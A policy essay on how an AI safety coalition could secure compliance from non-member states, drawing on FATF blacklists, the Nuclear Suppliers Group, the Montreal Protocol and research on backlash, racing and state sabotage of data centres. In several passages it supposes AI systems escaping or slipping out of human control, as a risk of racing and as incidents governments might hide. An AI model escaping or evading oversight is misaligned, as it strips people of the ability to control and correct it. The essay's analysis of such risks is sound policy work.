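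The United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration only days before the meeting in Shenzhen. Building a coalition against China's influence evidently did not stop the two leaders from discussing AI risks. Anthropic has argued that talks with China work best when the United States defends its lead. The order of events fits that argument, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that both governments fear an AI accident and would have talked anyway.

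Direct talks between the two leading AI powers appeal to other states because a working incident channel would make everyone safer. But they also repeat an arrangement that many of these states resent in nuclear diplomacy, in which the leading powers set the rules among themselves. Kazakhstan and Singapore can join every AI organisation that admits them and still have no say in which guardrails the two presidents choose.

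## When do states follow rules made by a club they are not in?

States outside an AI coalition would have no vote on its safety rules, and most could ignore those rules without breaking any law. Earlier clubs of states faced the same problem, and some got almost every other government to adopt their rules. The results ranged from laws that few countries enforce to a whole class of chemicals nearly disappearing.

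### Three reasons to comply

Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) separates three reasons a state might obey a rule: it fears punishment (coercion), it has calculated that obeying is in its interest (self-interest), or it believes that it ought to obey (legitimacy). That belief may come from the content of the rule or from the way it was made, and a rule can be legitimate to one government and not to another.

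Coercion can look like self-interest, since a state under threat also calculates what is best for it. Hurd distinguishes them by asking whether the state ends up worse off than before. He mainly has physical force in mind, but the test also works for economic pressure. A coalition that offers new medicines in return for safety inspections is appealing to self-interest. Cutting off chips that a country already buys until it admits inspectors is closer to coercion.

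Each method takes continuing effort to sustain. Coercion works only under constant surveillance, and it breeds resentment that makes states less likely to comply voluntarily next time. Self-interest requires a steady flow of benefits, because states will leave when they get a better offer. Legitimacy is hard to build but takes less effort over the long run, because states that accept a rule mostly comply without enforcement. A coalition that relied on chip denial would have to keep its lead in chips indefinitely, and one that relied on benefits would have to keep offering more than China.

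Outside observers struggle to tell which of the three motives is at work, because high compliance fits all of them and officials' explanations are often self-serving. Hurd's main example of a legitimate rule is non-intervention, which most states seem to take for granted in a way that fear and calculation don't explain well. The many breaches that Krasner describes count against this. But if Hurd is even partly right, a coalition that entered foreign networks uninvited would be asking governments to accept a new rule while breaking one they already believed in.

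### Fair procedure or good results?

If legitimacy saves money in the long run, a coalition would want to know what produces it. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of an international organisation and compare how legitimate each group finds it. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an experiment conducted in four countries, covering economic, security and climate bodies. In it, people cared about both how an organisation makes decisions and what it achieves.

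Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, compared seven organisations, including the African Union and the UN Security Council, in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, and again found that procedure and performance both mattered. In a test described in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, a chapter from the same project, people saw several features of an organisation at once, and procedure and performance had larger effects than the organisation's power or purpose. A coalition would therefore probably gain more by showing who has a say in it and whether it works than by announcing that it exists to prevent catastrophe.

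A coalition with excellent procedures could still fail to win public support in a country whose own government criticised it. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's views of international organisations more than messages from the organisations themselves did, and criticism had more effect than praise.

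All these experiments measure what citizens think, but ministers decide whether to comply. Someone who considers a body legitimate may still not want to pay for following its rules. The history of actual clubs is better evidence.

### The money-laundering blacklist

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from moving drug money through banks, and later expanded its work to cover terrorist financing. FATF has only 39 members, mostly large economies. Its forty recommendations are not legally binding, but 206 jurisdictions have committed to following them, most through regional bodies that FATF's members encouraged. Julia Morse, a political scientist, said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that non-members had to comply whether or not they had helped make the standards.

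The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on countries by naming them on public lists. It named about two dozen "non-cooperative" jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001, stopped after strong criticism from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and started again in 2010. Most countries it now names go on what bankers call the grey list, which imposes no sanctions and has a deliberately friendly official title. In the first decade of the new system, FATF asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

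Morse argues that banks enforce the rules. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, and the grey list is a convenient guide to which countries are risky. Banks therefore delay or charge more for payments to listed countries, or stop doing business there. The listed country's own banks then lobby their government to change the law.

To test whether listing affected policy, Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law against financing terrorism. In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed had such a law, and none of those it went on to list did. Over the next 60 months, the probability of having one reached only about 25 per cent for an unlisted country but nearly 100 per cent for a listed one. Overall, listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. FATF picked countries with many failing marks and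 told them what to fix, so some might have reformed anyway. But a rise from zero to nearly all is hard to explain without the list, especially as Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed, took longer.

It is less certain that banks punish listed countries. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved money away from them. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran the analysis and found that missing data had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in Morse's model. The effect disappeared when they included all 47, but to do so they had to drop the control variables. Their result therefore weakens Morse's estimate but doesn't prove that listing is harmless.

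More recent work supports Morse. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated what each country's financial flows would have been without a listing, and also looked for sudden changes when FATF published its decisions. Grey-listing cut inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies, and only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss was recovered after delisting. On balance, the evidence now suggests that listing has a real financial cost. Fear of that cost may still have been enough to make states comply, because a finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave will probably change the law without waiting to see whether they do.

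Enforcement is much weaker than the laws. FATF (2022) reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the 120 countries it had assessed were at best moderately effective at getting banks, lawyers and other businesses to prevent money laundering. Only 10 per cent supervised those businesses effectively. About half had adequate rules for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9 per cent applied them well.

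On one measure, over 80 per cent of FATF members understood their own risks and responded well, compared with 19 per cent of countries that belonged only to a regional body. Governments that help to write rules may understand them better, but FATF's members are also richer, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations. Wealth does not guarantee good conduct. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) describes field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers properly, with wealthy countries among the worst.

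Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* complains that FATF has never listed some of the world's leading suppliers of financial secrecy, such as Singapore, Luxembourg and Japan, although secrecy abroad helps people move illicit money out of Africa. But FATF has listed Greece and Turkey, which are both Western allies. Morse writes that banks have cut off some small, poor countries altogether, and that for a while no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru.

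An AI coalition could copy the method of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), with chipmakers and cloud companies in place of banks. It would publish a list of countries with weak controls on AI, and companies worried about liability would become reluctant to supply them. Many countries would probably pass new AI laws within about five years. Judging by FATF's record, many of them would do little to inspect data centres, and without inspections the laws would not prevent accidents.

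### India and the nuclear suppliers

The London talks that followed India's 1974 nuclear test produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines for nuclear exports in 1978. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to international inspection. India refused to open its military sites, so it could buy almost nothing from members.

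The ban had some success in slowing India's nuclear programme, and it hurt the country's power stations, which were running short of uranium by the mid-2000s. But in thirty years it did little to get India to follow the club's rules. It did not make India accept the inspections or give up the bomb, which India tested again in 1998.

India changed its position when the United States offered it a deal. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its pause in nuclear testing and follow the suppliers' export guidelines. India had just passed a law tightening its controls on weapons-related exports, partly because the UN Security Council had required all states to have such controls. In return, the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers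 Group in September 2008 to exempt India from the 1992 condition, which allowed India to buy foreign uranium without giving up its weapons.

India follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines mostly out of self-interest. Following them also required little change, since India did not want its neighbours to acquire nuclear technology and was already proud of not having spread its own. Legitimacy played a small part at best, since Indian officials had spent decades calling the nuclear order unjust. India applied to join the group in 2016, but members decide by consensus and China objected that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so India has followed the guidelines without a vote on them.

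Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the exemption because it rewarded a country that had stayed outside the treaty, while states that had given up nuclear weapons got nothing extra. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China later sold it more reactors. An AI coalition that made a special deal with one important outside state, such as India or the UAE, could expect others to demand one too.

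### The ozone treaty

In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Because a country outside the treaty could have kept making and selling CFCs, the protocol required members to stop trading them with non-members. It exempted any non-member that could show it was following the rules.

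Developing countries with low consumption had an extra ten years to comply. This was not enough for China and India, which planned to provide hundreds of millions of people with refrigerators and wanted help to pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

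The members also changed who made decisions. Seven developing and seven developed countries would run the fund. Tightening the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered would need a two-thirds majority of all members, including a majority of each group, so poorer countries could block a change they considered unfair. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, and the world has since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally covered.

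All three of Hurd's motives probably contributed. The trade limits seem to have mattered most to exporters. South Korea joined in 1992 largely to protect its sales abroad, and Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, cut its CFC use for the same reason. The money mattered most to China and India. The shared vote made it harder to call the system a rich countries' club, although nobody can measure how much compliance the vote produced.

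The ozone problem was unusually easy to solve, partly because a few companies made most of the CFCs and were developing substitutes. CFCs can also be detected in the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists used readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell within a few years. Monitoring stations cannot detect a dangerous AI model running in someone else's data centre. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, but contrasts it with the slow response to climate change. Chesterman thinks AI is a harder problem than either, because it moves fast and governments do not agree on the problem.

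### How much compliance would AI safety need?

The answer depends on whether one country's failure could cause a disaster. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) begins with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance "must be watertight everywhere". Suppose that 20 outside states host powerful AI systems, and that a failure in any one of them would cause a catastrophe. If each state complies independently with probability p, the probability that all of them comply is p²⁰.

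| Each state's chance of complying | All of 5 states comply | All of 20 states comply | All of 100 states comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A compliance rate of 95 per cent would be excellent for most treaties, but with 20 states it leaves almost a two-in-three chance that at least one breaks the rules. For a 90 per cent chance that all 20 comply, each state would need a 99.5 per cent chance of complying. Compliance with the money-laundering rules is far lower than this in practice.

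The calculation probably overstates the risk, because most violations would not end in disaster. If each state complies with probability 0.95 and a violation has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, each state has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing one, and the chance that none of the 20 does is about 90 per cent. The states' decisions would also not be independent. If they all complied or all refused, perhaps in response to the same coalition policy, the chance of full compliance would be 95 per cent rather than 36, but in the other 5 per cent of cases all 20 would break the rules at once.

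Outside states matter far less if the danger grows with the total amount of computing power in use. On Froman's figures, countries other than the United States and China have 10 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Even if all of them were outside the coalition, 95 per cent compliance would leave only 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power outside the rules. If China refused to comply, that would leave out another 15 per cent, thirty times as much. A coalition worried about this kind of risk should spend most of its diplomatic effort on Beijing.

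Training the most powerful new models fits the second calculation, because it needs huge data centres that only a few countries have. A stolen or escaped model is closer to the first, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Abungu and colleagues add that developers in many countries could modify freely available models in dangerous ways. They also note that India had built 18 supercomputers, four of them among the world's 500 fastest, although these were small compared with the largest AI data centres.

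No club has achieved 99.5 per cent compliance on anything as hard to observe as AI. A coalition would therefore need more than compliance to manage risks that a single country could set off. It could protect its own models better against theft, so that fewer places held a dangerous copy, and it could help host countries detect and contain failures. Both measures would reduce the damage from a violation, and the second would also give a host government a reason to cooperate.

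### Would the current proposals work better?

Amodei's coalition would admit any country that met its standards. This gives outside governments a reason to start complying before they join, and it is a better offer than FATF made to most of the world. But Amodei does not say whether later members could vote to change the founders' standards, and he proposes no fund with a fixed budget. The plan also has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's exception for countries that follow the rules without joining. Such an exception would suit Vietnam or Kazakhstan, which might accept safety checks but would not want to join a bloc against a neighbour.

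The coalition's standards also combine safety with a ban on AI-powered repression. A government that rejected the ban would get no benefits even if it followed every safety rule. The coalition could offer some benefits for safety alone, but it would then be helping governments that Amodei wants to isolate. Help with cyber defence or medical research would be easier to justify than supplying chips, which a police state could use for surveillance.

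Ryan's main objection is that a closed coalition would struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy. It could not easily see into countries it had excluded, and those countries would have had no part in writing the rules. Ryan proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would begin a process on verifying the most advanced AI before the next major leap in capability.
- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
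- Experts would use the experience of arms control to design checks that work between rivals.
- A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The criticism about verification is right about China but weaker for most other states, because they have so little of the hardware used to train the largest models. The critique also focuses less on cost than on fairness. Ryan acknowledges that in 2001 the United States abandoned talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade, and concludes that work on verification should start early. Starting early is sensible for the technical design of the checks, which a few laboratories could begin now without a treaty.

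Giving a UN-linked body power over the most dangerous systems looks much less likely. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, recalls that governments discussing AI at a 2024 UN summit had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. The US government has since rejected international control of AI outright. New models also appear so quickly that a General Assembly process would be unlikely to finish before the next major advance in capability. Ryan's second step, inviting exposed states to help set the coalition's standards, is the most practical because a coalition could do it without anyone else's permission.

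Another reason to include countries of the Global South early, according to Abungu and colleagues, is that these countries' arguments can change what a treaty does. In climate talks, many of these governments argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and in patent disputes they argued that public health should come before intellectual property. Abungu and colleagues raise the possibility that these governments could come to believe highly capable AI is essential to their development. They would then probably see safety limits as a barrier to growth, and a coalition that consulted them only after setting the limits would find it hard to change their minds.

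Supporters of a small coalition can reply that including more states slows negotiations and weakens the rules. More negotiators mean more vetoes, and a treaty that 190 governments accept may require very little of any of them. Morse similarly argues that FATF's members could agree on strong rules because there were few of them. If a dangerous model is a year away, a weak treaty ten years from now would not help.

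An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between how strict a rule is and how many states follow it. A strict rule removes 90 per cent of the risk in each state that follows it, but only 60 per cent of states do, so it removes 54 per cent of the total. A softer rule removes 60 per cent of the risk in each state and 95 per cent of states follow it, so it removes slightly more of the total, 57 per cent. If negotiators weakened the softer rule until it removed only half the risk in each state, it would remove 47.5 per cent of the total, less than the strict rule. It is therefore worth weakening a rule a little, but not much, to get more states to follow it.

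The ozone treaty suggests that a club can sometimes have both wide membership and strict rules if it starts small and then shares power. The 1987 text required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. In 1990, while the members were creating the fund to attract China and India, they agreed to end production completely by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. They tightened the rules largely because of new scientific findings and cheaper substitutes, not because they had included poorer countries, but including those countries did not stop them. The treaty gave poorer countries more time to comply, which would be dangerous in an AI agreement if they used that time to build unsafe systems.

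A G20 agreement would be a middle course, and Britain could seek one when it holds the group's presidency in 2027. The agreement might cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union, so it covers most of the world's AI computing power with only about twenty negotiators. That makes it a good place to discuss the risks of training very large models. It is less suited to risks that any country could set off, because most poor states would take part only through the African Union or not at all.

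The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the most likely result is a vague text. Britain could strengthen it by proposing money for testing and incident response in poorer countries, and by letting states outside the G20 sign up with an equal say in later revisions. It would probably be most useful to make the promise to disclose incidents specific, because governments that agree to report an escaped AI agent could also agree in advance on how to shut it down.

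## What kinds of backlash does outside pressure produce?

Outside pressure can make a state more hostile, capable or secretive than it would otherwise have been. This backlash is hard to prove because nobody can observe what China would have done if the United States had never restricted its access to chips. Apart from founding rival institutions, outside states can respond to pressure by rallying nationalist support, developing substitutes for what they cannot buy, racing faster to build AI, or resorting to sabotage or concealment.

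### Nationalist rallying

People who are proud of their country may hear foreign criticism of its government as an attack on themselves. They think of reasons the critic is wrong, and a leader who defies the foreigners gains support. The Chinese Communist Party seems to find this useful. In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) found that the Party's main newspaper reported at least 228 instances of foreign human rights pressure on China between 1979 and 2011, including many that readers would probably never have heard about otherwise. The newspaper mostly chose to report criticism from the United States, especially when relations were tense.

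Gruffydd-Jones ran an experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read a short statement in which an American spokeswoman said that the Chinese government must improve women's rights. Another group read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read nothing. The American statement reduced dissatisfaction with women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign a petition by about 7.7 points. The African Union statement had no effect.

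At the end of the survey, people who had read the criticism saw an extra sentence that blamed the Chinese government rather than the Chinese people. The effect of the American statement then disappeared, which suggests that respondents had been defending their nation more than the Party. But they were answering the question a second time, which alone may have changed some answers. The experiment also measured immediate reactions, on a subject that people in China can discuss fairly freely.

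In *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China*, Gruffydd-Jones found a similar reaction to a real event. After President Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011, more Chinese people said their country was democratic.

Many people never read foreign criticism, however. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read, then randomly gave them an article about American criticism of China's early response to Covid-19 or one about monster films. About a third had chosen the criticism, and reading it barely changed their views.

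The people who had chosen something else were more nationalist on average. Reading the criticism raised their satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and their belief that China is democratic by 5.2 points. It hardly affected their opinion of China's Covid policy, but it also made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support an independent inquiry into that policy.

A government's response to criticism also depends on its relationship with the critic. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2018) studied 41,066 recommendations from a UN process in which governments review one another's human rights records. Among recommendations that dealt with similar issues and made similar demands, governments were six percentage points more likely to accept one from a critic whose UN voting record was one standard deviation closer to their own. The difference was eight points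 for recommendations that demanded a real change in behaviour. However, accepting a recommendation takes little effort, and the study does not show whether governments carried out the ones they accepted.

Friendly governments also criticise one another more gently. Rochelle Terman told UChicago News that shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to help.

Weak states can also defy pressure. Terman writes in Public Seminar that after Western governments condemned a Ugandan bill against homosexuality and suspended aid, the bill became a symbol of national sovereignty. President Yoweri Museveni had preferred a milder solution but signed it in February 2014. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, a review of Terman's book, Keen (2025) quotes a Ugandan journalist who called Obama's public threat "the very reason" for the signature. A Ugandan court annulled the law on procedural grounds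 later that year. Keen also reports that in Terman's American experiments, foreign criticism made US citizens less willing to campaign for human rights, so this reaction is not limited to autocracies.

Snyder (2019) finds that shaming has mixed effects across the wider research, depending on the conditions. The experiments also concern human rights, and people might react differently to chip controls or AI safety rules. If the pattern carries over, the coalition would do better to let a neutral body announce safety standards, and to criticise specific practices instead of whole countries. A chip ban hurts Chinese universities and companies, so state media can plausibly present it as an attack on China, even if the coalition's leaders say their quarrel is with the Party.

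### Do chip controls help China's chip industry?

Export controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, the American company that designs the world's leading AI chips. Chinese makers have clearly gained ground at home, although estimates of how much differ. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026) uses data from the research firm IDC. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) cites the brokerage Bernstein and Nvidia's chief executive. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) covers the market in July 2026.

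| Period | Source of the figure | Nvidia's share in China | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | Nvidia's chief executive | About 95% | – |
| 2025 | IDC | – | Nearly 41%, all makers |
| 2025 | Bernstein | About 40% | About 40%, Huawei alone |
| July 2026 | Li | – | Over 50%, all makers |
| 2026, forecast | Bernstein | About 8% | About 50%, Huawei alone |

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, also says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though it concedes that reliable figures for Nvidia are hard to get (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

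Critics of the controls say these gains were predictable and the controls were a mistake. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own and eventually weakens American leadership. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a Chinese national effort to become independent of Western chip technology. Huawei's founder leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

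Supporters of the controls answer that a larger share of the Chinese market does not make the chips good or plentiful. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025 called Huawei's weakness evidence that the controls were working. According to Tom's Hardware, the analysis estimated that Huawei's 910C chip ran trained models with roughly 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which was announced in 2022.

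Huawei's chips have since improved. The Associated Press reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 series is comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to run on Ascend chips. But Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, Chinese demand exceeds supply, and Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia to train their most advanced models. If Chinese chips were good enough and easy to buy, there would be little demand for smuggled ones.

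Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without controls China would import 9 units of computing power a year and make 1, and that with controls it imports 1 and makes 3. With controls, domestic output is three times as high and its market share is 75 per cent instead of 10, but the country gets 4 units in total instead of 10. The controls would stop limiting China's total computing power only when domestic production made up for all the lost imports.

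The controls have probably sped up the growth of China's chip industry and slowed its AI development so far. How much they contributed to the chip industry's growth is unclear, because China set up a national fund to support chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the main American restrictions. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China buys foreign chips while building up domestic production, so looser controls would not keep it dependent on foreign chips. Chinese regulators' reluctance to let companies buy the H20 fits this view.

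The machines that make advanced chips are much harder to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and China cannot buy them. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, opposes sweeping bans on chip sales but wants to keep the controls on these machines, and it expects those controls to hold China back in the near term.

Most outside states could never build such an industry but could buy chips from one. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt and plans to sell a new chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei will probably have few chips to export while China is short of them. If the shortage ends, American chip quotas on countries like India or Brazil would drive customers to Huawei.

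### Would an entente start a race?

The physicist Max Tegmark, who called the entente strategy a delusion, argues that if the West pursues it, China will almost certainly do the same. Each side would then cut corners on safety to get ahead. He believes researchers are closer to building AI that matches people at essentially all mental work than to learning how to control it. The winner would therefore probably lose control of its AI, and everyone would suffer. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because the winner would end up no better off than the loser, unlike in an ordinary arms race.

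Tegmark proposes that each country ban AI that cannot be shown to be controllable, while going ahead with AI tools that meet safety standards. Countries already regulate medicines and aircraft out of self-interest, and he expects the same to work for AI. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they could align them and press other countries to follow.

The usual reply is that China would race anyway. In 2017, seven years before Amodei wrote about an entente, its government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a more general reason to doubt that rivals would hold back. It argues that armed forces want the very capabilities, such as hacking, that would be meant to trigger a pause. Without a way to verify a pause, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

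China's 2017 AI plan shows that the country wanted to lead, but not how much risk it would accept to do so. Chinese policy has since emphasized spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services, which is compatible with a slower approach to the most dangerous systems. If Western states openly declared that they were seeking lasting superiority, they could strengthen the officials in Beijing who want to go faster, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership can measure that effect.

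Even if China would race regardless, the coalition may still do better to hold back. Suppose a country rates the harm of domination by a rival at 100 and the harm of losing control of AI at 1,000. Racing cuts its chance of being dominated from 60 to 20 per cent, which reduces expected harm by 40. If racing also raises the chance of losing control by 3 percentage points, it adds 30 in expected harm, and the country should race. If it raises that chance by 5 points, it adds 50, and the country should hold back even while its rival goes ahead.

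The break-even point in this example is 4 points, so the decision depends on how much danger racing adds. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who fear falling behind would accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which was three in a million.

Supporters of chip controls also reply that a large lead lets the coalition slow down and work on safety. It could, but only if the companies inside the coalition also stop racing one another. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, which brought him closer to Tegmark on pace, though the two still disagree about whether to build a coalition against China. A race is also less likely if each side can verify that the other is keeping to its limits, or if both governments come to believe that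 winning would be as dangerous as losing.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one great power came close to commanding AI far beyond everyone else's, its rivals would not only speed up but also try to disable the project. The leader might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate its rivals, and either outcome could threaten their survival. Their options range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, at worst, physical strikes on data centres.

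Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and very expensive to protect. A state that expects sabotage would have less reason to try for a monopoly. On this account, a coalition that sought the lasting military superiority Amodei wants would invite attack before achieving it.

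The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves step by step, and a rival might not know when a project had become too dangerous to tolerate. It could act too late, or attack a data centre that was only serving ordinary customers. Another difference is that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while a government that sabotages an AI project would be striking first, against something that may be legal and partly civilian, and the victim might hit back.

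Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a comparison, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium. An AI developer can likewise restart training from saved copies of a model. As AI methods become more efficient, a dangerous project may need less hardware and be easier to hide.

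Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the stand-off would need careful management, and they recommend clear understandings about how each side would respond, data centres far from cities, and inspections that separate dangerous projects from everyday services. The threat of sabotage could give a rival leverage to demand inspections. Inspections are the most useful part of the proposal for a coalition, because a rival that can see what a project is doing has less reason to attack it.

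No government has publicly admitted to sabotaging a rival's AI project to prevent a monopoly. This is only weak evidence against the theory that governments would do this, because a good covert operation would look like an ordinary technical failure. The threat of sabotage would encourage the leading country to hide its progress, which would make its rivals more suspicious.

### Why would a state hide an accident?

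If a country's AI system escapes or causes serious harm, fear of the coalition's response might lead its government to stay silent and hope to contain the problem. That government may be the only one that knows at first, and others would want an early warning so they could protect their own networks. But reporting the incident would reveal a weakness and could give the coalition a reason to cut off chips, demand inspections or send its own defensive AI into the country's servers.

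The evidence comes from fields other than AI. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for nearly three days, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. China initially withheld information about the SARS outbreak that began in late 2002. Foreign pressure was not the main cause of the secrecy in either case, since both governments also hid bad news from their own people.

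South Africa's experience in 2021 is closer to what a coalition might provoke. Its scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that it was being punished for its good science. Other governments learned from the bans that honesty can bring penalties, though the measures may have seemed prudent to the countries that imposed them.

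A coalition could encourage governments to report accidents by promising not to restrict their access to chips because of an honest report. Suppose that, without this promise, a government that reports an accident would lose chip access worth 20 and receive outside help worth 5, for a net loss of 15. If it hides the accident, it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and losing 50, for an expected loss of 10, so it will stay silent. With the promise, reporting brings a gain of 5 and becomes the better choice.

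Aviation already uses a version of this bargain. American pilots who promptly report unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. A government would need similar protection for information it volunteered, although the coalition could still act if the government refused to fix the problem. The promise would not persuade a state that feared a military attack more than losing chips. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could help those two countries, but other governments have no comparable protection.

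### Who can resist, and what would inaction cost?

Among the outside states, probably only China could compete to build the most advanced AI or replace most of its foreign chips with its own. China and Russia both have the cyber forces to attack a large AI project repeatedly. A single damaging attack might come from another state, since North Korea has shown that a poor country can have skilled hackers. Stopping a great power's whole AI programme would be much harder.

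Weak states can push back in ways that take fewer resources. Uganda defied Western donors without a chip industry. Any state that hosts AI systems could keep quiet about an accident, and one hidden accident could do more damage than years of hostile speeches from a large country. Weak states can also refuse inspections or, if China has chips to sell, change suppliers.

Doing nothing also has risks. Without chip controls, China would probably have more computing power for its armed forces and its surveillance system. Without shared defences, a stolen model could reach terrorists before governments had prepared. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a bid for dominance, but they also reject a policy of no restrictions because it would leave dangerous AI open to terrorists. Silence can also be harmful. Keen, who studied Sudan's famine in the late 1980s, found that governments' reluctance to criticise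 did serious harm and that public exposure later helped to end it.

The balance between security gains and backlash therefore differs from measure to measure. China has already built up much of its substitute industry and would keep it if the controls ended, so maintaining them adds less backlash than introducing them did. The controls also still limit China's computing power for now. Extending quotas to countries such as India and Poland would create new resentment and new customers for Huawei, and would improve security much less.

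The case for lasting military dominance is the weakest, because that aim gives China its strongest reasons to race and to consider sabotage. The coalition could defend its members' networks and deter attacks on them without trying to stay permanently ahead. It would give up little by comparison if it protected governments that report accidents, and it could offer that protection to every outside state, including China.
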